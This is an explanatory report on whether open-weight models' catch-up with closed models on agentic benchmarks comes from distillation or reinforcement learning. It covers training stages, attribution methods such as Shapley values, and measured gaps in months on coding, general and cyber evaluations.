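# How much of open models' catch-up on agent benchmarks comes from distillation, and how much from reinforcement learning

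## Open models, distillation and reinforcement learning

An open-weight model, or open model, is an AI model that anyone can download and run because its developer publishes its weights, the numbers set in training that determine its behaviour. Developers usually keep the training data private. The best-known open models of 2026 come from Chinese companies: Kimi from Moonshot AI, GLM from Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI), Qwen from Alibaba, and DeepSeek's models. Closed models, such as OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude, stay on their developers' servers, and outsiders use them through an app or an API, which lets one program send requests to another.

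Developers now build both kinds of model to work as agents, which carry out tasks over many steps. An agentic benchmark sets tasks that require tools, such as a terminal or a search engine, and grades the results. SWE-bench Verified, for example, consists of 500 real bug reports and feature requests from 12 Python projects, and a model solves one by editing the code so that a set of tests passes. The model works inside a scaffold, a program that passes its commands to the tools and returns the results, so the score depends on both the model and the scaffold.

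Open models match the scores of closed ones months later. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months on its general capabilities index, and its *Open-weight models* gives six to seven months for cyber tasks. Open-model developers have far less compute. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers Zhipu and MiniMax combined. Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, scores 148 on the general index, against 150 for GPT-5, released in August 2025. It used an estimated eleventh or so of GPT-5's training compute, though the GPT-5 estimate is speculative. According to the newsletter Interconnects, many specialists would have expected the gap between open and closed models to grow.

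Epoch AI lists three ways to make up for scarce compute: inventing better methods, copying other people's, and training on the outputs of stronger models, which is usually called distillation. The rival explanation for open models' catch-up on agent tasks is that their developers run large-scale reinforcement learning (RL) themselves, whether or not they invented the method. Developers use distillation and RL at different stages of building a model.

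### The stages of training

In pretraining, the developer adjusts a model's weights so that it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text and code. The resulting base model can continue almost any document, but its training data includes very few in which somebody runs a command, reads the error and tries again. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (Singhal, Jennings and colleagues, 2026), a recipe from the chip company NVIDIA, notes that pretraining corpora contain almost no agent interactions, and that the usual training passage of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens is too short to hold a whole code repository.

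Mid-training fills that gap. NVIDIA's version continues next-token training on passages of up to 256,000 tokens, for up to 500 billion tokens in total. Code changes and the discussion around them make up 41 per cent of the mix, whole repositories 20 per cent, repeated pretraining data 20 per cent and trajectories 10 per cent. A trajectory is the full record of one attempt at a task, including the reasoning, tool calls, tool results and final answer. Some of NVIDIA's trajectories come from earlier teacher models. *From SWE-ZERO to SWE-HERO* (2026) used Alibaba's open Qwen3-Coder-480B as the teacher for two collections in the mix.

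That tenth of the mix has a larger effect than its size suggests. Singhal and colleagues gave one model 100 billion tokens of mid-training with and without the trajectories, then identical fine-tuning. The model solved 63.5 per cent of SWE-bench Verified with the trajectories, 60.5 per cent without them and 59.7 per cent with no mid-training at all. The differences are small and come from a single model, but they show that a model can pick up another model's behaviour before fine-tuning, the stage where most people look for it.

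*daVinci-Dev* (2026) describes the dominant approach to post-training coding agents as supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on selected trajectories, followed by RL. In SFT, the model is trained to predict example trajectories token by token. In RL, it makes its own attempts, and training makes it more likely to repeat what it did in the ones that scored well.

### One repair task, learned in two ways

One task in SWE-bench Verified is to fix a bug in xarray, a Python library for labelled data. The library's `swap_dims()` method should not modify the original dataset, but under some conditions it does. The model receives the bug report and the repository, but not the tests that will grade its fix. Some of these tests fail until the bug is fixed, and others already pass and must keep passing.

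That bug comes from the benchmark, but training tasks have the same form. *SWE-Master* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives a complete recipe for training on them. For the SFT stage, the researchers used two open models from other developers, MiniMax-M2 and GLM-4.6, as teachers and had them make 3 to 12 attempts at each task. On a bug like the one in xarray, a teacher might search for the method, open the file, write a script that reproduces the fault, edit a few lines, run the tests and submit. The researchers discarded every attempt that failed, ran past 100 turns or contained malformed commands. They also dropped tasks that the teachers always or never solved. Generating many attempts and keeping only those that pass a check is called rejection sampling.

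The student, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, then trained on the surviving records. Given the bug report and everything up to step 12, for example, it had to predict what the teacher wrote at step 13. It could see the terminal's output, but predicting that output did not count towards the training error, because the aim was to teach the model to act. The student ran no code at this stage and learned by imitating the teacher's successful repairs. *SWE-Lego* (2026) points out that successful trajectories often contain wrong turns, which plain imitation can reinforce.

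In the RL stage nobody supplies a solution. The student attempts each task four times, in a working copy of the repository, with up to 150 turns per attempt. An attempt earns a reward of 1 if its final code passes every test and 0 if any test fails. (It earns one half if it ran out of turns or time and the code as it then stood passes.) The training program scores each attempt against the other three:

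advantage = own reward − average reward of the other attempts

If one of four attempts passes, its advantage is 1 − 0 = 1, and each failure gets 0 − 1/3 = −1/3. The update makes the tokens of the passing attempt somewhat more probable and those of the failures less probable. Every turn in an attempt, perhaps a hundred in all, gets the same advantage, so it doesn't show which turn decided the outcome. But the update does act on the student's own habits. After RL, the model edited and ran code more often and worked longer before submitting.

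Song and colleagues report 57.8 per cent on SWE-bench Verified after SFT and 61.4 per cent after RL. They report 6.2 per cent for the untrained student, but with a different scaffold, so some of the increase to 57.8 per cent may not be due to training.

### On-policy learning and the cold start

In RL, a model's policy is how it chooses its next action. Learning from the model's own attempts is therefore called on-policy, and learning from another model's attempts is called off-policy. The distinction matters more as tasks get longer. A student trained only on a teacher's trajectories has practised only in situations the teacher reached. If it makes a mistake the teacher would not have made, it ends up in a situation it hasn't trained on, where it is more likely to make further mistakes.

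In his course lecture *Synthetic Data and Modern Post-training Methods*, Nathan Lambert uses a result from imitation learning theory to estimate how a student model's errors accumulate. If the student departs from the teacher with probability ε at each step of an L-step task, and each departure can spoil all the remaining steps, the expected total error can grow in proportion to εL². If the teacher instead corrects the student in situations the student reached, the error grows in proportion to εL. Lambert treats this as an analogy for language models, since a token is rarely just right or wrong.

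Another reason standard RL needs the model's own attempts is that its update formula uses the ratio between the probability the current model gives a token and the probability given by the model that generated it, at the time of generation. For text from a closed model, the second probability is usually unavailable. Generating the attempts also takes most of the compute in RL, according to Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, and a developer cannot substitute another model's output for them. Epoch AI also concludes that labs short of compute still have to build their own RL environments and do the training themselves.

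The rule has exceptions. Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Every Rollout Fails*, let a stronger model write a short stretch in the middle of a failed attempt, after which the learner carries on alone. They built this method because RL stalls when no attempt succeeds. If all four attempts at the xarray-like bug fail, every advantage is 0 − 0 = 0, and the task teaches nothing. *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the chance that a group of G attempts, each with success probability p, contains both a success and a failure:

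s = 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

The chance of success, p, falls quickly as tasks get longer. In the stylised model of *Learning from All-Failed Groups via First-Visit Coverage in Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026), an attempt succeeds only if every step is right, so p is the per-step chance raised to the number of steps. A model that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time would finish a 50-step task in about 0.5 per cent of attempts, and only about 4 per cent of groups of eight attempts would give RL a learning signal. At 97 per cent per step, the share of useful groups rises to about 86 per cent. Real agents can recover from mistakes, so their success rate falls less steeply, but RL does stall in practice. *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tracked 64,000 problems with eight attempts each per training step, and for many of them the model went a long stretch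 of training without sampling one correct attempt.

The usual fix is a cold start, a first round of SFT that makes the model competent enough to produce successes that RL can reward. How much it helps depends on how capable the model already is. Hou and colleagues started with a version of Qwen3-8B that had been given a light cold start to learn the tool formats and solved 11.2 per cent of SWE-bench Verified. RL alone raised its score to 15.9 per cent. SFT on a stronger Qwen model's successful trajectories raised it to 21.5 per cent, and RL after that SFT brought it to 24.4 per cent. The newer Qwen3.5-9B solved 53.2 per cent before this training, and the choice of method made little difference to it. It reached 58.4 per cent with RL alone, 57.9 per cent with SFT alone and 59.9 per cent with both.

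*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), an essay from inside the AI company Zyphra, presents a view that developers sometimes express: other models' outputs serve mostly as cold-start data, the large gains come from RL, and getting the first successes is rarely the bottleneck. A lab without a teacher can run rejection sampling on its own model's attempts, which takes some compute, and DeepSeek showed early on that RL can teach reasoning to a base model without a cold start. The results of Hou and colleagues fit this view for a model that already solves half its tasks, but not for a weak model on long tasks. Rejection sampling cannot help if none of the model's attempts succeed. Singhal and colleagues warn, however, that very long SFT can reduce how much a model later gains from RL.

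### What people call distillation

In 2015 Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean used "distillation" in a narrower sense than is common today. Suppose that at some point in a repair the teacher gives the token "copy" a probability of 60 per cent, "replace" 30 per cent and all other tokens 10 per cent between them. Distillation in the 2015 sense trains the student to match all of these probabilities by minimising −Σ q(k) log p(k), where q(k) is the teacher's probability for token k and p(k) is the student's. If the teacher outputs "copy", somebody who has only its text can minimise only −log p(copy), which is ordinary SFT, as Lambert shows in his derivation.

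Interconnects notes that the APIs of closed models do not expose the probabilities that the 2015 method requires. Many also hide the reasoning that precedes an answer. People therefore use "distilling a closed model" to mean SFT on its visible text, or on reasoning extracted from it. Even specialists mix up the two senses of distillation. Epoch AI says DeepSeek's R1-Distill models were made by probability matching, while Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) describes them as plain fine-tuning on text. The second account fits Epoch AI's own note that the training set consisted of 800,000 written examples.

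"Distillation", used loosely, covers several practices that have little in common. One is imitating a closed rival. *SWE-Next* (2026) reports fine-tuning student models on 3,700 trajectories from Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5-mini. Imitating another developer's open model, as Song and colleagues did with GLM-4.6, is technically the same operation, but the teacher's weights are public and its reasoning can be read.

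Developers also use distillation to merge their own specialist models. RL in one field tends to erode skills in another, so DeepSeek trained separate experts for V4 with SFT and RL, then combined them in a single student. Xiaomi did much the same for MiMo-V2-Flash. Hugging Face's survey describes the common method, on-policy distillation, in which the student generates the attempts and the teachers score every token. This requires the teachers' token probabilities and normally a shared vocabulary, which is why it is mostly used within one developer's family of models. Much of the skill such a student gains came from the same developer's RL, so a report that mentions "distillation" at this stage is not evidence of copying from anyone else.

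A developer can also use another model without imitating its solutions. Singhal and colleagues had a language model check whether bug reports matched the code changes filed under them. Song and colleagues used a model to choose among finished repairs by predicting test results instead of running the tests. A model can also grade attempts during RL. The learner then trains on-policy, from its own attempts, but its rewards depend on the other model's grades.

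The public dispute is about external distillation from closed models, which the closed developers' terms of service forbid for competing products. Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* dates such accusations by OpenAI, Anthropic and the White House to between February and April 2026. The accusations don't cover merging a developer's own specialist models or learning from an open model, although an open model may pass on what its developer took from a closed one. They partly cover grading, because Anthropic's complaint, as Interconnects quotes it, includes the use of Claude as a reward model. That would feed Claude's judgements directly into another developer's reinforcement learning.

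## What it would mean to give distillation a share of the catch-up

To ask how much of the catch-up came from distillation is to ask about something that didn't happen: the same developer building its model without the outputs of closed rivals. The effect of distillation is the difference between that imagined history and the real one. It can be a difference in score:

effect in points = score reached − score the developer would have reached without rival outputs

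Or it can be a difference in time:

effect in months = date the developer would have reached that score without them − date it did

Dividing the effect by the whole gain, in the same units, turns it into a share.

Both definitions hold the closed models fixed, which matters because closed developers use RL too. If RL adds 25 points to both the best closed model and an open one, the gap between them stays the same, but an open developer that skipped RL would be 25 points further behind. Epoch AI is asking about the gap when it asks whether a method helps labs with little compute more than labs with a lot. The counterfactual instead measures how much an open developer would lose without the method.

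We also have to specify how distillation would be removed in the imagined history. Epidemiologists face the same problem when they estimate what share of deaths is due to obesity. Levine (2006) argues in *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?* that such a share has no clear meaning until we specify the intervention that would remove the cause. Reducing obesity through diet and exercise would not prevent the same number of deaths as reducing it through liposuction.

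One intervention on distillation would be for a closed developer to block a lab's accounts. The lab would still have its current model, which may already have learned from the developer's model and can write training data for its successor. A block would therefore set the lab back less than never having had access. The standard health statistic, the attributable fraction, measures the effect of never having had access. Ferguson, O'Connell and O'Donnell (2020), in *Revisiting sequential attributable fractions*, stress that it compares the real population with one in which the risk factor was always absent. That case is hard to create for language models. Microsoft tried to train a recent model to reason without using other models' reasoning, but *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* doubts that it kept all such text out, because so much of it is now on the public web.

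Distillation's share also depends on how distillation is defined. Levine points out that broadening the definition of a risk factor always increases the share of disease attributed to it, provided the people added are at raised risk. Likewise, distillation's share will grow if the definition includes grading by Claude, or imitation of an open model that had itself imitated Claude, as long as those practices helped.

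### An invented example

In an invented example, a developer's model solves 20 per cent of an agentic benchmark. Training it to imitate a closed model's trajectories raises the score to 45. RL alone raises it from 20 to only 30, because the model seldom earns a reward. Imitation followed by RL raises it to 70. If the best closed model scores 75, the two methods together cut the gap from 55 points to 5, and the task is to divide those 50 points between them.

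If distillation comes first, it raises the score from 20 to 45, which is 25 points or 50 per cent of the total gain. If RL comes first, distillation raises the score from 30 to 70, which is 40 points or 80 per cent. The results differ because the methods help each other. Distillation alone adds 25 points and RL alone adds 10, so if the effects were additive, the final score would be 55. The other 15 points come from the interaction between the two methods, and the whole interaction is credited to whichever method comes second.

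| How to count | Distillation | RL | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation first, then RL | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| RL first, then distillation | 80% | 20% | 100% |
| Average of the two orders | 65% | 35% | 100% |
| Each method alone, added to the starting model | 50% | 20% | 70% |
| Each method removed from the finished model | 80% | 50% | 130% |

The total in the last row is 130 per cent because it counts the 15 shared points twice. Without imitation the finished model drops from 70 to 30, and without RL it drops from 70 to 45. Each drop includes those 15 points. Health statistics often overlap in the same way. *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* reports that the separate shares of oesophageal cancer deaths attributed to five risk factors, including smoking (39.1 per cent) and alcohol (31.8 per cent), sum to 115.8 per cent. Many of those deaths needed more than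 one cause, and removing any one of them would have prevented the death.

Developers that publish scores for each stage normally give one after SFT and another after the RL that follows. For the invented model these would be 45 and 70, which looks like an even split. A reader couldn't work out from those two scores that RL alone reaches only 30.

Distillation's share can also fall while its effect stays the same. Nathan Lambert argues, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, that distillation matters less now that developers have scaled up RL, because SFT used to supply far more of the gain over the base model. Suppose that more RL takes the invented model to 95 instead of 70. If distillation is counted first, its share drops from 50 to 33 per cent, although it still adds 25 points. Removing distillation might even lower the final score by more than before,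 if the longer RL run depends on the start that distillation gave it.

### Averaging over the orders

The 65 per cent in the table is a Shapley value. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, describes it as a player's expected marginal worth "to a coalition formed at random". In this case the players are training methods and their worth is in benchmark points. With two methods there are two possible orders, so

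distillation's value = ½ × 25 + ½ × 40 = 32.5 points

and RL gets ½ × 10 + ½ × 25 = 17.5 points. Put another way, each method keeps what it adds alone and takes half of the interaction.

Audoly, McGee and colleagues (2025), in *A Practitioner’s Note on the Shapley-Owen-Shorrocks Decomposition*, recommend the method to economists because it is the only one with all four of these properties: the shares add up to the total, they don't depend on the order in which causes are removed, a cause that never changes the outcome gets a share of zero, and the shares of a combined outcome are the combined shares of its parts. If the causes don't interact, the choice of method doesn't matter. *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference* (2024) notes that the effect of adding a cause alone, the effect of leaving it out and its Shapley value are then all equal.

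Researchers have already divided up AI progress in this way. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) used Shapley values because its model of image classifiers was nonlinear and allowed no simple attribution. It credited 30 to 55 per cent of the improvement to more computing power. Better algorithms accounted for 25 to 70 per cent, according to a summary in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). That later paper found that compute contributed more than algorithms to progress in language models.

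Later work gives a reason to be careful with such divisions. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured several improvements to pretraining one at a time. Multiplied together, the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold reduction in the compute needed for the same performance, but the measured reduction from all of them together was 7.9-fold. These improvements overlapped, whereas the methods in the invented example reinforce each other. In Hou and colleagues' results for Qwen3-8B, SFT and RL also overlapped slightly, together adding 1.8 points less than the sum of their separate gains.

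The size of a gain also depended on scale. Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, had a 7.9-fold advantage over an older design at one performance target and a 29-fold advantage at a more demanding one. They did not study RL, but if gains from distillation and RL also depend on scale, their shares in a small model may be a poor guide to their shares in a model a hundred times larger.

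Levine cites an older and more basic objection. In a 1978 paper, the statistician Oscar Kempthorne held that dividing up causation is meaningless when several factors jointly determine an outcome. The Shapley value is open to this criticism. No decision available to the invented developer would lower its score by 32.5 points. Giving up imitation would lower it by 40 and giving up RL by 25, and somebody might really want to know those two figures. The average is a convention for sharing out the 15 points, and it is most useful alongside the four scores it came from.

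### What a developer would do instead

So far, distillation has been removed without being replaced, but a real developer would try to replace it. Suppose the invented developer could use its own filtered attempts, or solutions written by people it hired, and reach 65 after RL. Losing the rival's outputs would then lower its score by 5 points, or 10 per cent of the gain, compared with 40 points if it did nothing. The 40 points measure how much the finished model draws on its rival's data. For a policy of restricting access, the 5-point figure matters, because it is what the developer would lose if the rival cut it off.

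Several writers think good substitutes for distillation exist. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* argues that China has plenty of experts who could write out solutions, as American data companies pay people to do. It says labs prefer to learn from models (as Zyphra does) because people are slower and much more expensive. *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill*, from the newsletter Interconnected (not Interconnects), predicts that a cut-off would be a temporary setback and would hurt independent labs more than big technology companies.

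Another open model can also serve as the teacher. According to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*, the American company Thinking Machines started the SFT of its Inkling model with data from Kimi K2.5. Lambert adds that the strongest model is often not the best teacher, and that teams with fully open recipes have struggled to switch to stronger teachers. But if the open teacher learned from a closed model, using it removes only part of the closed model's influence.

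These are informed opinions, and how much a cut-off would hurt probably varies by field. Lambert thinks SFT on a rival's outputs is most useful when a model enters a new domain. He gives the physics benchmark CritPt as an example because American labs are far ahead on it. There a developer may have few successful attempts of its own to train on, and its replacement score might be closer to 35 than to 65. A developer that has to generate its own attempts with a fixed amount of compute also has less left for RL.

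The estimate for RL should also allow for a substitute. A developer that could not run RL might buy more demonstrations, and it would then lose fewer than 25 points. Comparing RL's 50 per cent, which assumes no substitute, with distillation's 10 per cent, which assumes one, would make RL look more important than the example justifies.

### Points, compute and months

The choice of unit can reverse the ranking. Suppose distillation took 2 per cent of the invented developer's post-training compute and RL took the other 98 per cent. Suppose also that the developer would need two more months to reach 70 if it had to use its own data instead of the rival's outputs, and eight more months if it had to find a way to get there without its RL system. Distillation then ranks first by points lost (40 against 25), but RL ranks first by compute and by delay.

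The amount of compute used for distillation is a poor measure of its value, because developers distill largely to avoid using more compute. Interconnects calls it "a shortcut to more compute". An alternative is to estimate how much extra compute would have produced the same score, but the estimate depends on the test. When DeepSeek trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on the outputs of its R1 model, the gain on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, was equivalent to a several-fold increase in pretraining compute. On MATH, a set of competition problems, Epoch AI puts the equivalent increase at multiple orders of magnitude.

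Delay already includes substitution, since it measures how long the developer would take to reach the same score by other means. It can also depend on how fast closed models improve if, as is common, an analyst converts missing points into months by looking up how long those models took to gain them. Epoch AI's four-month general gap, for example, equals 8 points on its index. A 5-point loss is a one-month delay if closed models went from 65 to 70 in a month, and a six-month delay if they took half a year. Interconnects doubts that the effect of distillation will be easy to measure as a time gap.

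### Causes other than distillation and RL

The invented example attributes the whole gain to two methods. Real developers also improve their models in other ways.

- **Stronger pretraining.** People in the Chinese industry told the newsletter aiproem, in *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs*, that DeepSeek's open base models let other labs start near the frontier and close the remaining distance through post-training. The base also affects what imitation can do. In Epoch AI's figures for the students of R1, a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6 per cent on the AIME mathematics competition, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9.
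- **Published methods.** Several labs built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first, o1, some of them with several times less training compute. DeepSeek has contributed methods of its own, such as the RL algorithm GRPO. Closed developers can read its papers too, so Epoch AI doubts that copying ideas favours the labs with less compute by very much.
- **Hired talent.** Researchers take unpublished knowledge with them when they change jobs, but they move in both directions. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after Epoch AI adjusts for purchasing power.
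- **Training aimed at benchmarks.** This can raise a score without a matching gain in ability. Interconnects thinks the way Chinese labs approach benchmarks makes them look a little closer to the frontier than they are.

Interconnected also mentions data from a company's own products, such as Xiaomi's records of how people use its devices. Adding causes makes the arithmetic much harder. If each cause is either present or absent, two causes require four scores, while six require 64 and can be added in 720 orders. Any of the six may also interact with the others.

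### The data a clean answer would need

To divide the catch-up cleanly between just distillation and RL, we would first need the four scores from one full-size base model in the same scaffold, with enough repeated runs to distinguish a real interaction from noise. Developers publish the final score and sometimes the score after SFT. Even they may not have the score for RL without any rival data, because getting it means paying for another large RL run with a worse expected result.

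An outsider would also need to know which models' outputs went into training, in what quantity and at which stage, including outputs used only for grading. Developers of open models usually keep that private. Developers of closed models can see some of it in their usage logs, but only for the accounts they trace. Interconnects notes how hard it is to know what else the labs collected, from the same company or from others. To compare the resources used, an outsider would need figures for the compute and staff time that went into each stage, and Epoch AI says it lacks enough data even on labs' total compute budgets. To express the result in months, they would need the dates when internal versions reached each score.

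Measuring substitution requires one more experiment, which repeats the same training run at the same cost but replaces the rival's outputs with the developer's own attempts or human-written solutions. A company that relied heavily on a rival would have good reason to run this test in case it lost access, but little reason to publish the result. Academic groups can publish this test and all four of the basic scores, but they can only afford to do the work on models far smaller than Kimi or GLM.

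## How far open models trail on agentic benchmarks, measured over time

Analysts usually express the open-closed gap in months. They take an open model's score on some test, look up when a closed model first reached that score, and count forward to the open model's release:

gap = release date of the open model − date a closed model first reached its score

yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, applies this formula to the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that scores models on a broad set of benchmarks. GLM-5.2 came out in mid-June 2026 with 51 points. GPT-5.4 had been the first closed model to get that far, in early March, so the gap was 3.4 months.

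That gap is backward-looking, because it measures how long ago a closed model first reached the level that the best open model has just matched. A forward-looking gap starts from the best closed model of the day and runs until an open model matches it. In June 2026 the best closed model on this index was Claude Fable 5, with 60 points, and no open model had matched it yet. The 3.4 months between GPT-5.4 and GLM-5.2 are both the backward-looking gap for June and the forward-looking gap for March. An average of recent forward-looking gaps has to leave out every closed model that no open model has matched yet. Those are likely to include the models that take longest to match, so the average comes out too small.

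Other details of the rule matter as much. For each day, Epoch AI measures the time since the closed frontier was last no better than the best open model available that day. Kimi K2.5, for example, appeared on 27 January 2026 with roughly the same score as GPT-5, which was released on 7 August 2025. The formula above gives a gap of 5.7 months. But GPT-5's level remained the closed frontier until Gemini 3 Pro arrived on 18 November, so Epoch AI's rule gives only 2.3 months. Under that rule, the gap also grows each day until a better open model appears. If none had appeared by early April, the gap would have grown from 2.3 to 4.6 months.

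### Gaps on general indices

Only some of the benchmarks in Epoch AI's general index involve tools. In its October 2025 study, Epoch AI found that open models had trailed by about three months on average since January 2023, with a 90 per cent interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months, and by 7 points on the index. Its later figures, for January to May 2026, are four months and 8 points. The rise from three months to four is weak evidence that the gap widened, because the earlier interval contains the later figure and Epoch AI changed its method from averaging over score levels to averaging over days.

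The four-month gap also depends on a lenient criterion. Epoch AI treats an open model as level with an older closed one if the open model scores higher in at least 5 per cent of resampled versions of the benchmark data. If the open model's estimated score has to be strictly higher, the gap is six months. OpenAI took eight and a half months to gain a similar 8 points, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5.

The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) used outside data to put the gap at a similar four to eight months. Analysts disagree more about the trend. yaroslavvb's widest gap is 9.8 months, for DeepSeek V3 in December 2024, and the narrowest is 2.2 months, for DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, which looks like steady progress by open models.

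A comparison of 17 mostly general benchmarks suggests the opposite. It measures the gap as the time between a closed model first passing a threshold on a benchmark, usually a multiple of 5 per cent, and an open model passing the same threshold. About 110 such measurements put the current gap at four to six months on the nine public benchmarks and eight to ten months on the eight private ones. On both kinds, the gap was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and it has grown since.

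One series reaches its widest gap within about a month of the other reaching its smallest. A single release can move these numbers by months, and yaroslavvb warns that an index built from today's hard tests does a poor job of ranking early models, because they all score near the bottom. Neither trend is reliable enough to support a causal argument.

The newest score also comes from a general index. In October 2026 Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro through its API and promised the weights by 4 November. According to Willison (2026), Artificial Analysis scored it at 55, ahead of GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1, all at 53, and behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. If no other closed model had reached 55 before Opus 5.5 came out on 22 September, Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed the closed models by about a month, or by six weeks counting to the promised date for the weights. Artificial Analysis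 must have rescaled the index since June, when the older Fable 5 scored 60, so the October scores cannot extend yaroslavvb's series directly. Z.ai's GLM-5.4 followed in November, also without weights at first.

### Results on agentic tests alone

General indices include exam-style tests on which open and closed models now score nearly the same. In an evaluation by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 90 per cent on the science questions of GPQA-Diamond and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 91. Agentic tests show clearer differences between the models, but their results cover only a short period and some are missing.

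The longest agentic series comes from METR, a research organisation that measures the length of task a model can complete half the time, based on how long the task would take a human expert. The last open model in the update log of METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which runs to May 2026, is Kimi K2 Thinking, added in November 2025. On the task suite then in use, it handled tasks of about an hour, level with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is more than eight months older. METR has since moved to a larger suite, and the forum user louismegatron notes that its results include no Chinese model.

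CAISI has tested Chinese models since September 2025, when it published its first evaluation of DeepSeek. This series may stop too. Press reports said CAISI had been blocked from publishing model assessments, and in August 2026 US congressman Ro Khanna wrote to the Commerce Department to ask why (Khanna, 2026).

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) tested models on 70 narrow cyber tasks, such as finding a vulnerability or reverse-engineering a program, and on attacking simulated networks called cyber ranges. One range, The Last Ones, involves a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

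*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), from the research firm SemiAnalysis, averages four tests into a composite for coding, search and office work. Terminal-Bench 2.1 sets tasks on a command line, BrowseComp-Plus requires research by search, τ³-banking belongs to the tau-bench family of customer-service tests, and DeepSWE covers software engineering.

The table collects these agentic results. "Over" marks a lower bound, used where the open model scored below every closed model in the row. The closed model it matches must then be older than all those listed.

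| Open model | Test | Open result | Closed models | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking, Nov 2025 | METR time horizon, older suite | about an hour | level with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 8 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | SWE-bench Verified, by CAISI | 56% | Opus 4: 67%, GPT-5: 63% | over 5 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Cybench (hacking), by CAISI | 40% | Opus 4: 47%, GPT-5: 74% | over 5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, Apr 2026 | SWE-bench Verified, by CAISI | 74% | Opus 4.6: 79%, GPT-5.5: 81% | over 2 |
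| DeepSeek V4 Pro | PortBench (private coding), by CAISI | 44% | Opus 4.6: 60%, GPT-5.5: 78% | over 2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Narrow cyber tasks, by AISI | | level with Opus 4.5 | 5 |
| Kimi K2.6, Apr 2026 | Four-test composite, by Cloutier and colleagues | 56.3 | passes Opus 4.5 | 4.8 |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Four-test composite, by Cloutier and colleagues | 72.4 | passes GPT-5.2 | 6 |
| GLM-5.2 | Narrow cyber tasks, by AISI | | level with Opus 4.6 | 4 |
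| GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones, by AISI | step 11 of 32 | level with Opus 4.5 | under 7 |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | The Last Ones, by UK AISI / CAISI | step 17 of 32 | best US models: step 28.5 | not given |

On agentic tests where an open model can be matched to an earlier closed one, the gap is four to eight months. AISI thinks the gap has narrowed on cyber tasks. It estimates six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025, and four to seven months for the two recent ones. Because AISI ran both sets of tests itself, this is a better comparison over time than one that combines different testers' results. But it covers few models, and AISI doesn't expect it to predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

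UK AISI / CAISI (2026) tested Kimi K3 three months after those jumps, using a limited set of cyber tests because of how the model was hosted. Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the best closed models. On ExploitBench, in which a model tries to turn 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks, Kimi K3 never gained the ability to run arbitrary code, while the leading models gained it on an average of 20 flaws.

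That shortfall may not have lasted long. Willison quotes a September comparison by Anthropic's red team on 100 tasks from its private exploit benchmark. GLM-5.3 took full control of a program in 4 per cent of trials and Mythos Preview in 6 per cent. Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 had never succeeded. With rates this low, the difference between 4 and 6 per cent could easily be chance.

### Test settings, hosting and self-reported scores

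A single model's gap can vary by benchmark. DeepSeek V4 Pro trails by 2.2 months on the Artificial Analysis index, five months on AISI's narrow cyber tasks and about eight months on CAISI's suite. On The Last Ones, it scores below Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older. According to CAISI, the model looks about two months behind on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report.

CAISI committed to its benchmarks before it saw the results, so it did not pick them to make DeepSeek look bad. It weights five domains equally. DeepSeek V4 Pro is close to the leaders in science and mathematics, and most of its eight-month lag comes from cyber tasks, the private coding test PortBench and the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. CAISI found GLM-5.2 similar in overall ability to GPT-5.2, which was six months older. The GLM-5.2 results did not include ARC-AGI-2, so the change from eight months to six does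 not establish a trend.

Poor hosting can make the gap look wider than it is. Anyone can host an open model, and a faulty or over-compressed installation can lower its scores without an obvious error. This is a particular risk for private benchmarks. METR, for example, has to find a host that runs the model correctly and keeps no record of the tasks. AISI also did not use the developers' own services or make a special effort to tune its set-up for open models, and it thinks it slightly underestimated them as a result.

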